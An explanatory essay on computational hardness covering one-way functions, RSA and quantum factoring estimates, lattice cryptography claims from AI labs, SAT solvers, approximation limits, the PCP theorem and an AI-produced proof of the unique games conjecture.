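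The weaker 1990 conjecture can't support bounds that depend on logarithmic factors. Suppose some points in a k × k grid are linked, and we want to choose one point from each row so that all the chosen points are linked to one another. Trying every choice takes k<sup>k</sup> steps, or 10<sup>200</sup> for k = 100. If ETH were true, no algorithm could do much better. The 1990 conjecture leaves room for one that takes 2<sup>k</sup> steps, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) explains that the new 3-SAT algorithms are not known to give a comparable improvement. Stefan Szeider has proposed adopting the hardness of this problem as a new hypothesis. Brunner and colleagues already list several weaker conjectures to use if the 1990 one fails too.

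In an AFP interview published by The Standard, the three reviewers reacted differently to the news. Paturi said that ETH had shaped a great deal of research, which would not simply disappear, and the work of Brunner and colleagues supports him. Williams, a prominent sceptic of the hypothesis, thinks the result could make computing much more efficient in many settings. Impagliazzo was less cheerful, and would have preferred the discovery to come from a person who could explain how they had thought of it and whose hand he could shake. He saw no immediate consequences for most people and no threat to security from the current algorithms, but said that later extensions might require stronger encryption.

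## What do cryptography and quantum computing show about hardness on average?

P ≠ NP and the exponential time hypothesis both concern the worst case. P could differ from NP even if a fast program solved all but one in a million of the 3-SAT formulas of each size. A cipher that a fast program could break for all but one in a million keys would be useless, because computers choose keys at random. Encryption needs a problem that is hard on almost every instance the key-making program produces.

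In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a cipher based on the NP-complete problem of finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total. Adi Shamir broke the basic version four years later. He did not need a fast algorithm for the general problem, because the cipher used only special instances, which turned out to be easy.

### One-way functions

The person who receives an encrypted message has to be able to read it, so a cipher needs hard problems that come with their answers. Cryptographers get them by starting with the answer and computing the problem from it. This requires a one-way function, which has two properties:

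- A program can compute the output from the input in polynomial time.
- If the input is a random string of n bits, a polynomial-time program that sees only the output has almost no chance of finding an input that produces it. For every fixed k, its chance of success eventually falls below 1/n<sup>k</sup>.

The usual example is multiplying two random primes. Multiplying 101 by 113 to get 11,413 takes a few steps by hand. Recovering the primes from 11,413 by trial division takes 26 divisions, one for each prime up to 101. The inputs have to be prime because products of random whole numbers are often easy to factor. For example, three-quarters of them are even.

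RSA, which Ron Rivest, Shamir and Leonard Adleman published in 1977, relies on this function. According to IlSoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?*, a common type of key, RSA-2048, uses two primes of about 1,024 bits each, and their product has 617 decimal digits. Multiplying the primes by the school method takes about a million single-bit multiplications. Factoring the product by trial division would mean trying more than 10<sup>305</sup> primes.

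Better methods exist, but they are still slow. In September 2026 Eric Lu of the company Cognition used one of them, the general number field sieve, to factor RSA-260, an 862-bit number from an old set of public challenges. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026), this took about 4,900 days of graphics-processor time, spread over many processors, and cost roughly $414,000. By the standard formula for the sieve's running time, leaving out lower-order terms, a 2,048-bit number would take about 90 billion times as much work, or more than a trillion years on one processor.

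Two other results from that autumn also left RSA-2048 intact. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported that the agents had reduced the resources needed to attack 1,024-bit keys, while keys of 2,048 bits and above remained secure. On 25 November Google published a claimed improvement on the best *proven* running time for factoring, which had stood since 1992. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) explains that the number field sieve already seems to run about that fast, but only if certain unproven assumptions hold. Google had not yet released the Lean files. The new bound contains such a large constant that it improves on the 1992 bound only for numbers more than ten trillion digits long.

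### When random instances are as hard as the worst ones

For a few problems, including the discrete logarithm, researchers have proved that random instances are as hard as the hardest ones. If we start from 2, keep doubling, and write down the remainders after division by 11, we get 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6, 1. The discrete logarithm problem is to find the position of a given remainder in this sequence, which for 9 is six.

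Suppose a program could solve only 1% of cases for some large prime used in place of 11. Given a case it can't solve, we could double the remainder a random number of times to get a random case, and run the program on that. In the example with 11, doubling 9 three times gives 6, which is in position nine, and subtracting the three doublings gives 9's position, six. With the large prime, the program would almost certainly solve at least one of a few hundred such random cases. So for a given prime, either nearly every case is hard or every case is easy.

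Learning with errors has a similar guarantee. Suppose the secret is the pair (3, 5) and we again keep only remainders, this time after division by 17. Four times the first number plus seven times the second is 47, which leaves 13. We add a small random error and publish the result as about 14. Without errors, school algebra could find the secret from two such equations. With errors and hundreds of unknowns, the algebra magnifies the errors until they hide the answer. In 2005 Oded Regev proved that a fast algorithm for random instances would give a fast quantum algorithm for the worst cases of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

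Nobody has found such a guarantee for an NP-complete problem. In 2006 Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan showed that reductions of a common type can't provide one unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. This is one reason a proof that P differs from NP might not yield a secure cipher.

### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds, any of which could be ours as far as anyone could prove. He imagined a schoolteacher trying to set a problem that the young Carl Friedrich Gauss couldn't solve.

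| World | What is easy and what is hard | Are secrets possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P equals NP, or nearly so. Gauss can quickly solve any problem whose solution the teacher can check. | Almost never. |
| Heuristica | Hard instances exist, but random ones are easy. The teacher needs about as long to find a hard problem as Gauss needs to solve it. | Almost never. |
| Pessiland | Random instances can be hard, but there are no one-way functions. The teacher can stump Gauss, but only with problems whose answers the teacher doesn't know either. | Almost never. |
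| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, so the teacher can set hard problems and know the answers. Public-key encryption is impossible. | Yes, between people who have already shared a key. |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption is possible. The teacher and another pupil can agree on a secret while Gauss listens to every word. | Yes, even between strangers. |

The one exception to "almost never" is that, in every world, two people can keep a message secret if they already share a random key as long as the message.

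Most cryptographers act as if we live in Cryptomania, but nobody has ruled out any of Impagliazzo's five worlds. The claimed refutation of ETH doesn't rule any out either. A proof that P differs from NP would exclude only the simplest version of Algorithmica.

The distinction between the last two worlds became topical in July 2026, when Anthropic published attacks that its Claude Mythos model had found on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the cipher AES. The cryptographer Matthew Green discussed the attacks in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). In a passage that Willison (2026) reposted, he argued that this was the best possible time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, since the world was already choosing new ones. He added that this would not hold if AI undermined every hard problem, or if we live in Minicrypt, where every replacement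 for RSA would eventually fail too.

### Shor's algorithm

Quantum computing stopped being an unknown unknown in the 1980s, when the physicists Richard Feynman and David Deutsch described machines that would compute with quantum states. People could then ask whether such a machine could factor large numbers quickly. In 1994, 17 years after RSA was invented, Peter Shor showed that it could.

A quantum computer can do a huge number of computations in superposition, but reading the result reveals only one of them, chosen at random. Quanta Magazine's *Thirty Years Later, a Speed Boost for Quantum Factoring* (2023) explains that Shor avoided this difficulty for one task, finding the length of the cycle in a repeating sequence. That length is a property of the whole sequence, so the computer doesn't have to read any single value. Mathematicians already knew how to turn factoring into this task.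 For example, the powers of 7 leave remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1 when divided by 15, and then the cycle repeats. The cycle's length, four, makes it easy to work out that 15 is 3 × 5.

Shor's algorithm solves factoring and discrete logarithms in polynomial time, and nearly all public-key encryption in use when it was published relied on one or the other. Longer keys give little protection against it. Doubling an RSA key from 2,048 to 4,096 bits multiplies the work of Shor's algorithm by only about four, compared with about 800 billion for the number field sieve.

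In 2023, Regev found a variant of Shor's algorithm that takes about n<sup>1.5</sup> operations per run for an n-bit number, compared with about n<sup>2</sup> for Shor's, but it has to be run roughly √n times. Specialists had studied the problem for almost thirty years by then, yet Shor was still wrong about what was possible. He told Quanta Magazine that he would have expected any algorithm with this outline to fail.

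### Grover's search

Lov Grover's 1996 quantum algorithm applies to far more problems than Shor's but gives a much smaller speedup. If one of N keys opens a lock, and the only way to learn anything about a key is to try it, an ordinary computer may need N trials, while Grover's algorithm needs about √N. For 2<sup>128</sup> keys, that is about 2<sup>64</sup> trials.

The square root comes from the way quantum mechanics assigns probabilities. Each key has an amplitude, and the chance of reading that key is the square of its amplitude. At the start, every key has an amplitude of 1/√N. Each step of the algorithm adds about 2/√N to the amplitude of the right key, so bringing that amplitude close to 1 takes on the order of √N steps. With four keys, the amplitude starts at 1/2 and one step raises it to exactly 1.

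Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved that any quantum algorithm for this type of search needs on the order of √N steps, even before Grover found one that achieves it. Their theorem doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture. But it covers only unstructured search, in which a program can only test keys, so it doesn't show that 3-SAT is hard for quantum computers.

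Longer keys work well against Grover's algorithm, but not against Shor's. Grover's algorithm needs about 2<sup>64</sup> steps to find a 128-bit key, which would take almost 600 years at a billion steps a second. Sharing the search among 10,000 quantum computers makes it only 100 times faster. If that is not enough protection, doubling the key to 256 bits brings the number of steps back up to 2<sup>128</sup>.

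### How large a quantum computer has to be

Qubits, the quantum equivalent of bits, are prone to errors, so engineers plan to combine many physical qubits into each reliable "logical" one. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that 20 million physical qubits could break RSA-2048 in eight hours. In 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to under a million qubits running for less than a week. Aaronson's post *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits* discusses the next large reduction. He had persuaded the researchers to change their title because journalists would have thought they had already broken a key.

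Elliptic-curve keys, including those that protect Bitcoin, are shorter, and a smaller quantum computer could break them. U.Today's *Google Warns Quantum Computers Threaten Crypto* reported Google's estimate that this would take fewer than 500,000 physical qubits and a few minutes. Aaronson's *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* noted on 1 April 2026 that a group at Caltech had published a much lower qubit count in the same week.

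| Estimate | Key | Physical qubits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million |
| 2025 | RSA-2048 | under 1 million |
| 2026 | RSA-2048 | 100,000 |
| 2026, Google | 256-bit elliptic curve | under 500,000 |
| 2026, Caltech | 256-bit elliptic curve | about 25,000 |

Better algorithms and error correction cut the qubit estimate for RSA-2048 by a factor of 200 in seven years, without requiring new hardware. But using fewer qubits can make the computation take longer. A commenter under Aaronson's post gave the Caltech design's running time as about ten days for an elliptic-curve key, and relayed a figure of about 117 years, from an online discussion of the paper, for a compact version aimed at RSA-2048. Aaronson expects the reductions to end eventually, because a machine needs at least enough qubits to write down the key. That leaves room for a further reduction of at most about 100-fold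 for elliptic curves.

Several commenters were unimpressed because no quantum computer had properly factored a number larger than 21 with Shor's algorithm. Aaronson replied that this objection was like asking the Manhattan Project in 1943 for a small nuclear explosion. Existing machines had hundreds of qubits and made about one error in every thousand two-qubit operations. He argued that once error correction works, the numbers they can factor will grow very quickly. He did not claim to know when that would happen, but he would not rule out three or four years.

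### SIDH and the lattice claims

Because of Shor's algorithm, cryptographers have looked for public-key ciphers that quantum computers can't break. In 2011 David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed one called SIDH, based on isogenies, which are maps between elliptic curves. In July 2022 a version of it reached the fourth round of a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). At the end of that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published a program that recovered a key in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor.

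Researchers had studied SIDH for eleven years without breaking it, some of them trying to win the competition by eliminating rivals. The theorem that made the break possible had been in print since 1997, but in a part of pure mathematics that few cryptographers followed. Nearly everyone who tried to break SIDH lacked this knowledge, so their failed attempts were not independent. Other isogeny ciphers were not broken, because they don't publish the extra information that SIDH did.

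In April 2024 Yilei Chen claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattice problems, including learning with errors, which would have undermined most of the ciphers that NIST was about to standardise. Specialists found an error after eight days, and Chen withdrew the claim. TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography* recorded different reactions. Craig Gentry felt more confident because there was still no working attack. Shamir said that nobody yet knew whether the error could be repaired. Tal Rabin was struck that the error had taken eight days to find, and described cryptographic assumptions as a kind of social belief system.

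*A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, 2026) made a similar claim, announcing an algorithm that would also have solved learning with errors. In *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?*, fprox described what the algorithm would affect, and later added "No!" to the title. Like the earlier claim, this one failed. Both failures show that experts can need days to tell a real break from a false one, even with the full paper, but neither is strong evidence that the problem is hard.

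A claim that Anthropic published on 30 November 2026 has so far held up better, but it is much weaker. It concerns structured lattices, which designers use to make keys smaller. In ordinary learning with errors, every coefficient is random, so 256 equations in 256 unknowns require 65,536 random numbers. In the structured version, each equation repeats the previous one's coefficients shifted by one place, apart from a change of sign, so 256 numbers are enough to specify all the coefficients. NIST's main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on lattices of this kind.

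Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the new quantum algorithm applies when the structure is extremely large, whereas the standards use sizes of 256 to 1,024. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 researchers, estimated that an attack at real key sizes would take a number of quantum operations at least 302 digits long, or about 2<sup>1,000</sup> (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026). Older attacks need far less computation, but they are also impractical.

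The result still matters for the conjecture. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, the panel concluded that if designers scaled up the standards in a certain way, security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than experts had believed. The panel also expects others to improve the attack soon. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reported that the main claims come with Lean proofs. Anthropic said it now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices and, because of three companion papers, more in unstructured ones.

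Structured lattices have a guarantee like Regev's that random instances are as hard as the worst case of a structured problem. But this guarantee shows that random instances are hard only if the worst case is hard, and the new algorithm weakens the belief that it is.

The advice to users hardly changed. Ryan recommended that people already using the standards do nothing for now. On 2 December the US National Security Agency urged a move to post-quantum encryption. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Amazon, Apple and OpenAI were among the companies that joined the call. Delaying the move would leave people relying on RSA and elliptic curves, which a far smaller quantum computer could break.

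### Reports of undisclosed results

According to America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), posts and news stories had suggested since October that AI laboratories might have a way to break RSA. On 24 November Aaronson commented on his blog that he had heard "many, many rumors" that OpenAI, Anthropic or both could factor large numbers in polynomial time. The next day he posted that he was virtually certain that AI laboratories held at least one unpublished result that would break some of the encryption in use. Infobae reported that he based this on several sources he considered reliable. He had seen no details, and he warned that the story might have changed as people passed it on. He later added that the result he was nearly sure of fell far short of fast factoring. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026)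 describes the original comment as struck through.

On 27 November he wrote that he had specific information about one forthcoming theoretical result. America 2.0 reported that he expected it to pose no "imminent danger for any currently deployed cryptosystems". He had no such information about the more alarming rumours, but felt obliged to take them seriously.

Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency company Ledger, passed on a similar story of three breakthroughs, against factoring, elliptic curves and Ring-LWE (a structured form of learning with errors). CryptoPotato's *Scott Aaronson Is ‘Virtually Certain’ OpenAI or Anthropic Has Cryptography ‘Bombshells’* noted that neither laboratory had confirmed any of them. An app developer then posted that he had heard rumours of a laboratory cracking RSA-2048, and Elon Musk replied that he had heard the same from a few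 people.

Anthropic's lattice papers fit Aaronson's description of 27 November and suggest that the Ring-LWE rumour had some basis. But the algorithm that people had been calling a break needs about 2<sup>1,000</sup> operations. If there is a result behind the factoring rumour, it may be just as impractical. IlSoftware.it calculates that a polynomial-time factoring algorithm with n<sup>10</sup> steps would still need 41 million years for RSA-2048 at 10<sup>18</sup> steps a second. In early December, there was still no public evidence that anyone had broken RSA, elliptic curves or the lattice standards at the key sizes in use.

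The episode does show that some people can learn of evidence against a supposed limit on computation before everyone else does. Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption* reported that Anthropic privately shared its findings with several cryptographers on 16 November. For two weeks they knew that a published belief about structured lattices was probably wrong, while everyone else had no reason to doubt it.

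Such gaps have lasted much longer. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a cipher equivalent to RSA in 1973, and the agency kept it secret until 1997. In 1994 Don Coppersmith revealed that he and his colleagues at IBM had known since 1974 about a powerful method of analysing ciphers, which academics published only around 1990. Until then, anyone who judged the strength of ciphers from the open literature would have missed the best method then known. All evidence from failed searches is subject to the same bias, because successful searches that stay secret don't appear in the public record.

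Google published its elliptic-curve estimate without revealing the quantum circuit behind it. It instead gave a zero-knowledge proof that a circuit of the stated size exists. Justin Drake, a co-author of that paper, told people to assume from then on that the best algorithms would be censored, and thought that a blackout in academic publications would be a sign of it. The question of whether to publish had reminded Aaronson of the physicists who calculated in 1940 how much uranium a chain reaction needs and did not publish the answer. The cryptographers he most respects rejected the comparison and told him that decades of experience had taught their field to publish.

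## Do hardness results bind a system that needs only good answers?

Breaking a cipher requires exactly the right key, but most useful work is less demanding. A delivery company needs a short route, not provably the shortest, and only for its own customers. NP-hardness theorems don't directly cover this case. If a problem is NP-hard and P differs from NP, every polynomial-time algorithm fails on infinitely many instances, because a programmer could fix a finite number of failures by storing the right answers in a table. But the theorem doesn't establish how common these instances are, how large the smallest one is, or how far wrong the algorithm's answers are.

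Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that complexity hardly limits AI, partly because there are several ways around hardness results. A program can aim at typical instances instead of the worst ones, specialise in one kind of data, or settle for an approximate answer. People can also change the problem. For example, they can put barcodes on a warehouse floor so that a robot with poor vision can find its way.

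### SAT solvers and typical formulas

Chip makers routinely use SAT solvers to check that a circuit matches its specification, and package managers use them to find software versions that work together. Gwern also lists computer security, theorem proving and planning as uses. In 2022 Amazon reported running about a billion queries a day through programs built on SAT solvers, many of them to check who can access customers' data.

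Modern solvers save work by recording the cause of each contradiction. Suppose a formula includes the conditions "not a or b", "not a or not b or c" and "not b or not c". If the solver sets a to true, the first condition forces b to be true and the second forces c to be true, which breaks the third. The solver then adds "not a" to the formula. With 100 variables, those few steps rule out half of the 2<sup>100</sup> assignments.

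This works well when contradictions have short causes. A formula that describes a chip often has this property, because each component connects to only a few others. Nobody has a complete theory of which industrial formulas are easy, so engineers usually have to run the solver to find out.

Random formulas have no such structure. To generate one, we can pick three variables at random for each condition and negate each variable with probability one half. The formula's difficulty depends mostly on the number of conditions per variable. Each condition excludes one-eighth of the assignments, so with n variables and m conditions the average number of solutions is 2<sup>n</sup> × (7/8)<sup>m</sup>.

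| Conditions per variable | Average number of solutions, 100 variables | What a solver typically finds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> | A solution, quickly |
| 4.27 | 220,000 | Either answer, after the most work |
| 8 | 5 × 10<sup>−17</sup> | A contradiction, fairly quickly |

In 1992 David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque found experimentally that formulas take the most work to solve where about half of them have solutions. For large formulas, calculations using methods from physics place this threshold at about 4.27 conditions per variable, but proofs show only that it lies between 3.52 and 4.49. The average number of solutions is still large at the threshold because a few formulas have a huge number, although many have none.

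Even for random formulas, difficulty depends on the task. A method based on the physics of disordered magnets can find solutions to formulas with a million variables and 4.2 conditions per variable. Above the threshold, the task is instead to prove that no solution exists. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi showed in 1988 that, for these formulas, the type of proof most solvers construct almost always has exponential length. Near the threshold, several hundred variables can be too many for a solver to complete such a proof. So typical instances can be hard too, as cryptography requires, and a solver's success on chip designs is little evidence of how it will do on random formulas.

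### How close to the shortest tour

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of places. For many years, the largest instance solved exactly had 85,900 points, taken from a computer chip. Proving in 2006 that the tour was the shortest took about 136 years of processor time. Gwern reports that by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. That tour is about 7.5 million kilometres long, so the shortest one could be at most about 3,600 kilometres shorter.

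The programs that find such routes start with any tour, remove a few links, reconnect the pieces in a shorter way, and repeat. To judge the result without knowing the best tour, researchers solve an easier version of the problem that allows fractions of a link. Every real tour is also allowed in the easier version, so no tour can be shorter than the easier version's best solution.

For places on a flat map, good approximation is possible even in the worst case. In 1996 Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell independently showed that for any fixed percentage, such as 1%, a polynomial-time algorithm can always find a tour at most that much longer than the shortest one.

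If the distances can be arbitrary numbers, no such guarantee is possible unless P equals NP. For example, we might want to know whether a network of 100 points has a round trip that visits every point exactly once using only the network's links, which is an NP-complete problem. We give each linked pair a distance of 1 and every other pair a distance of a million. If the round trip exists, the shortest tour has length 100. If not, every tour is longer than a million. An algorithm that always came within a factor of 1,000 of the shortest tour would answer the question, because it would return a tour no longer than 100,000 if the round trip exists and one longer than a million if it doesn't. The same construction works for any fixed factor and any number of points.

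### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In a simple model, the chain is a string of beads laid along a grid without crossing itself. Some beads repel water, and the best fold puts the most pairs of these beads next to each other. On a flat grid, 100 beads have about 3 × 10<sup>42</sup> possible shapes. In 1998 Pierluigi Crescenzi and colleagues proved that finding the best fold on a flat grid is NP-hard, and Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved the same for a cubic grid.

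The technology writer Ramez Naam, quoted by Gwern, listed some important cases of protein folding among exponentially difficult problems. But in 2020 AlphaFold, a machine learning system from Google DeepMind, predicted the shapes of most proteins in an international test about as accurately as many laboratory measurements. Its median error for a protein's backbone was about one ten-millionth of a millimetre, less than the width of an atom.

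AlphaFold's success doesn't contradict the theorem, because the two concern different problems:

| | NP-hardness theorem | AlphaFold |
|---|---|---|
| Which chains | Every possible chain of beads | Mostly natural proteins |
| What counts as correct | A fold with the most contacts | The shape seen in experiments, with small errors |
| Length | Grows without limit | Usually a few hundred amino acids |
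| Extra information | None | Known structures and related proteins from other species |

A protein that couldn't fold reliably would usually be useless to the cell, so evolution tends to eliminate sequences with no easily reached shape. The hardness proofs instead use artificial chains, designed so that finding the lowest-energy fold also solves another NP-complete problem. A cell couldn't quickly find that fold either, unless its physics could solve NP-complete problems efficiently. A natural protein also need not reach its lowest-energy shape.

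The related proteins help because amino acids that touch tend to change together over evolution, so these shared changes reveal which parts of the chain are close. AlphaFold's accuracy fell substantially for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives. A machine learning system can therefore do well on an NP-hard problem if its data contain regularities that the worst instances lack, but success on such data doesn't show that it could handle the worst instances.

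### The PCP theorem

Some theorems also limit approximation. They rely on the PCP (probabilistically checkable proofs) theorem, which Arora and several colleagues proved in 1992. It shows that certificates for problems in NP can be rewritten so that a checker needs to read only a few randomly chosen bits.

An ordinary certificate, such as an assignment for a formula with a million conditions, might break just one of them, and a checker who tested ten at random would almost certainly miss it. The rewritten certificate is only polynomially longer, and it spreads any error across many of the checks. If the formula has a solution, some certificate passes every check, and if it has none, every certificate fails at least a fixed share of the possible checks. If that share were 1%, 1,000 random checks would miss a false certificate only about four times in 100,000, however large the formula was.

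The proofs use error-correcting codes to do this spreading. The Hadamard code, for example, replaces a string of bits with the parity of every subset of them. Three bits have eight subsets, and changing any one bit changes the parity of exactly four. The encoding of k bits has 2<sup>k</sup> entries, so the proofs use the Hadamard code only on short pieces of the certificate and more compact codes for the rest.

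We can turn checking into an approximation problem by treating the bits of the certificate as variables and writing each possible check as a few conditions on the bits it reads. This turns any 3-SAT formula into a new one. If the original has a solution, so does the new one, and otherwise every assignment breaks at least a fixed share of the new conditions. An algorithm that could always satisfy nearly as many conditions as possible would distinguish these cases and so solve 3-SAT.

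### Why seven-eighths is the limit for 3-SAT

The PCP theorem shows that some limit exists but not where it is. For conditions with three different variables, the limit is seven-eighths, the share that random values satisfy on average. An algorithm can always reach this share by setting one variable at a time so that the average never falls. In the four-condition formula used in earlier sections, random values satisfy 3.5 conditions on average:

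1. Making a true leaves the average at 3.5, as would making it false.
2. Making b true raises it to 3.75, whereas making it false would lower it to 3.25.
3. Making c false raises it to 4, so all four conditions hold whatever d is.

Håstad proved that no fast algorithm can guarantee more unless P equals NP. He designed a checker that reads three bits of a certificate and tests whether the number of ones is odd or, for some triples, even. He showed that it is NP-hard to distinguish collections of such tests where some certificate passes 99% from those where no certificate passes even 51%. The same holds for percentages closer to 100 and 50.

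Each test is equivalent to four 3-SAT conditions, because the rule that a, b and c contain an odd number of ones excludes four of their eight settings, and each condition excludes one. All four conditions hold if the rule holds, and exactly three hold if it fails. When half of the rules hold, 87.5% of the conditions hold (half of 100% plus half of 75%). Håstad needed a more complicated checker to prove the same limit for formulas that can be satisfied completely.

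### Max-Cut and 0.878

The Max-Cut problem is to split the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A random split puts half the links between the groups on average. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson published a much better method, which guarantees an average of at least 87.8% of the maximum.

Their algorithm first gives each point an arrow in a space of many dimensions, choosing the directions so that linked points have arrows as nearly opposite as possible. Choosing these directions is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently. The algorithm then slices the space in two at random through the centre and groups together the points whose arrows fall on the same side.

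For a triangle, the three arrows point 120 degrees apart. A random slice separates two arrows with a probability equal to their angle divided by 180 degrees, so it cuts each link with probability two-thirds. That gives two cut links on average, the most any split of a triangle can cut. In general, the algorithm gives each link a score of (1 − cos θ)/2, where θ is the angle between its two arrows, and the total score is at least as large as the best cut. The chance of cutting a link is always at least 0.878 times its score, and the ratio is lowest at an angle of about 134 degrees.

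Håstad proved that guaranteeing more than 16/17 of the maximum cut, or about 94.1%, is NP-hard. For years nobody could prove whether a fast algorithm could guarantee more than 87.8%. These percentages concern only guarantees, and Goemans and Williamson's own tests on random networks usually produced cuts within about 4% of the maximum.

### The unique games conjecture

Subhash Khot proposed the unique games conjecture in 2002. It concerns a problem that starts from a list of equations, each giving the difference between two variables as a remainder after division by a fixed prime p. If p is 7, for example, the equation x − y = 3 means that x must be 2 when y is 6. The games are called unique because the value of either variable in an equation determines the value of the other.

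The conjecture is that, for a large enough constant p, finding an assignment that satisfies 1% of the equations is NP-hard even if some assignment satisfies 99%. The same should hold for percentages closer to 100 and 0, with larger primes. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) points out that 1% can be better than random guessing, which satisfies only 0.1% when there are 1,000 possible values.

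If all the equations can be satisfied at once, the problem is easy. We can guess the value of one variable, work out its neighbours' values, and so on, trying each of the p possible starting values if necessary. This method fails when 1% of the equations are wrong. If the wrong ones are scattered at random, the probability that a chain of equations avoids them all is 37% for a chain of 100, but only 0.004% for a chain of 1,000.

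If the conjecture is true, Goemans and Williamson's 0.878 is the best possible guarantee for Max-Cut unless P equals NP. Khot and three colleagues published this result in 2004, but their proof relied on an unproven statement about voting systems. Two of the four and another mathematician proved that statement soon afterwards. In 2008 Prasad Raghavendra extended the Max-Cut result to all problems where the goal is to satisfy as many conditions as possible, and each condition involves a fixed number of variables with a fixed number of possible values. If the conjecture is true, semidefinite programming gives the best possible guarantee for all of these problems, again unless P equals NP.

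Many experts doubted the Unique Games Conjecture. In 2010 Arora, Boaz Barak and David Steurer found a subexponential algorithm for unique games, which made the problem look easier than typical NP-complete ones. *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) reports that some people expected a refutation. That year Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra completed a proof of a weaker version, in which only about half of the equations, rather than 99%, can be satisfied. Barak, until then a prominent doubter, called the proof very strong evidence for the full conjecture.

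Khot originally wanted to understand how hard it is to colour a network so that linked points have different colours. In September 2026 Minzer and two students, Yumou Fei and Shuo Wang, posted a proof that even if three colours are enough, finding a valid colouring with any fixed number of colours, such as a million, is NP-hard. The paper, *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026), replaces Khot's equations with looser rules, in which one variable's value can leave four options for the other. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), the three researchers rushed to publish after hearing rumours that OpenAI had proved the unique games conjecture itself.

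### OpenAI's proof and its readers

Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, describes OpenAI's claimed proof of 6 October 2026 as a polynomial-time translation from 3-SAT into unique games. It turns satisfiable formulas into systems of equations where nearly all can hold at once, and unsatisfiable formulas into systems where almost none can. The Lean version has 475 files and proves the full statement, along with the PCP theorem and the main theorem behind the 2018 result. The conjecture arose as an intermediate goal while the model was working on a different question about the limits of semidefinite programming.

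Moshkovitz found the paper almost unreadable at first. In messages that her husband quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she wrote that the paper cited earlier work without explaining how it avoided known obstacles, and she called its new code "alien craziness". She needed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model to gather the basic claims about the code from different parts of the paper.

By the end of October, Moshkovitz had studied the proof with Khot, Håstad, Minzer and others. In the abstract reproduced in Aaronson (2026, *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*), she describes the main innovation as a Hadamard code with a noise test. According to Xie, the test makes random changes that rarely affect a correct encoding but expose the more complicated patterns that could otherwise imitate one. Earlier researchers tried to do this with more complicated tests but couldn't fit them into the rest of the proof.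 The new construction changes the noise instead, so that it can use the 2018 theorem.

The proof seems likely to stand because several of the people best qualified to find a mistake have examined it closely, and they now have both an explanation of why it works and a Lean check. Huxiu reports that OpenAI withdrew three other manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error and corrected 14 more, but according to Xie, the unique games proof doesn't depend on any other manuscript in the release.

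The Lean check still has to match the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found a mismatch in another OpenAI proof, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, where the Lean code seemed to use a different argument from the paper. Xie did not run the Lean code for unique games. Other researchers have not yet settled on what to call the result. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (October 2026) still calls the statement a conjecture, while *Min-CSPs on Complete Instances III* (November 2026) cites OpenAI's manuscript by its title, "The Unique Games Theorem".

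If the proof is correct, unique games are hard, and those who expected a fast algorithm were wrong. Moshkovitz had never doubted the conjecture. OpenAI also released separate proofs, which don't use the unique games conjecture, of the best possible limits for Max-Cut and similar problems, so those limits might hold even if this proof has an error.

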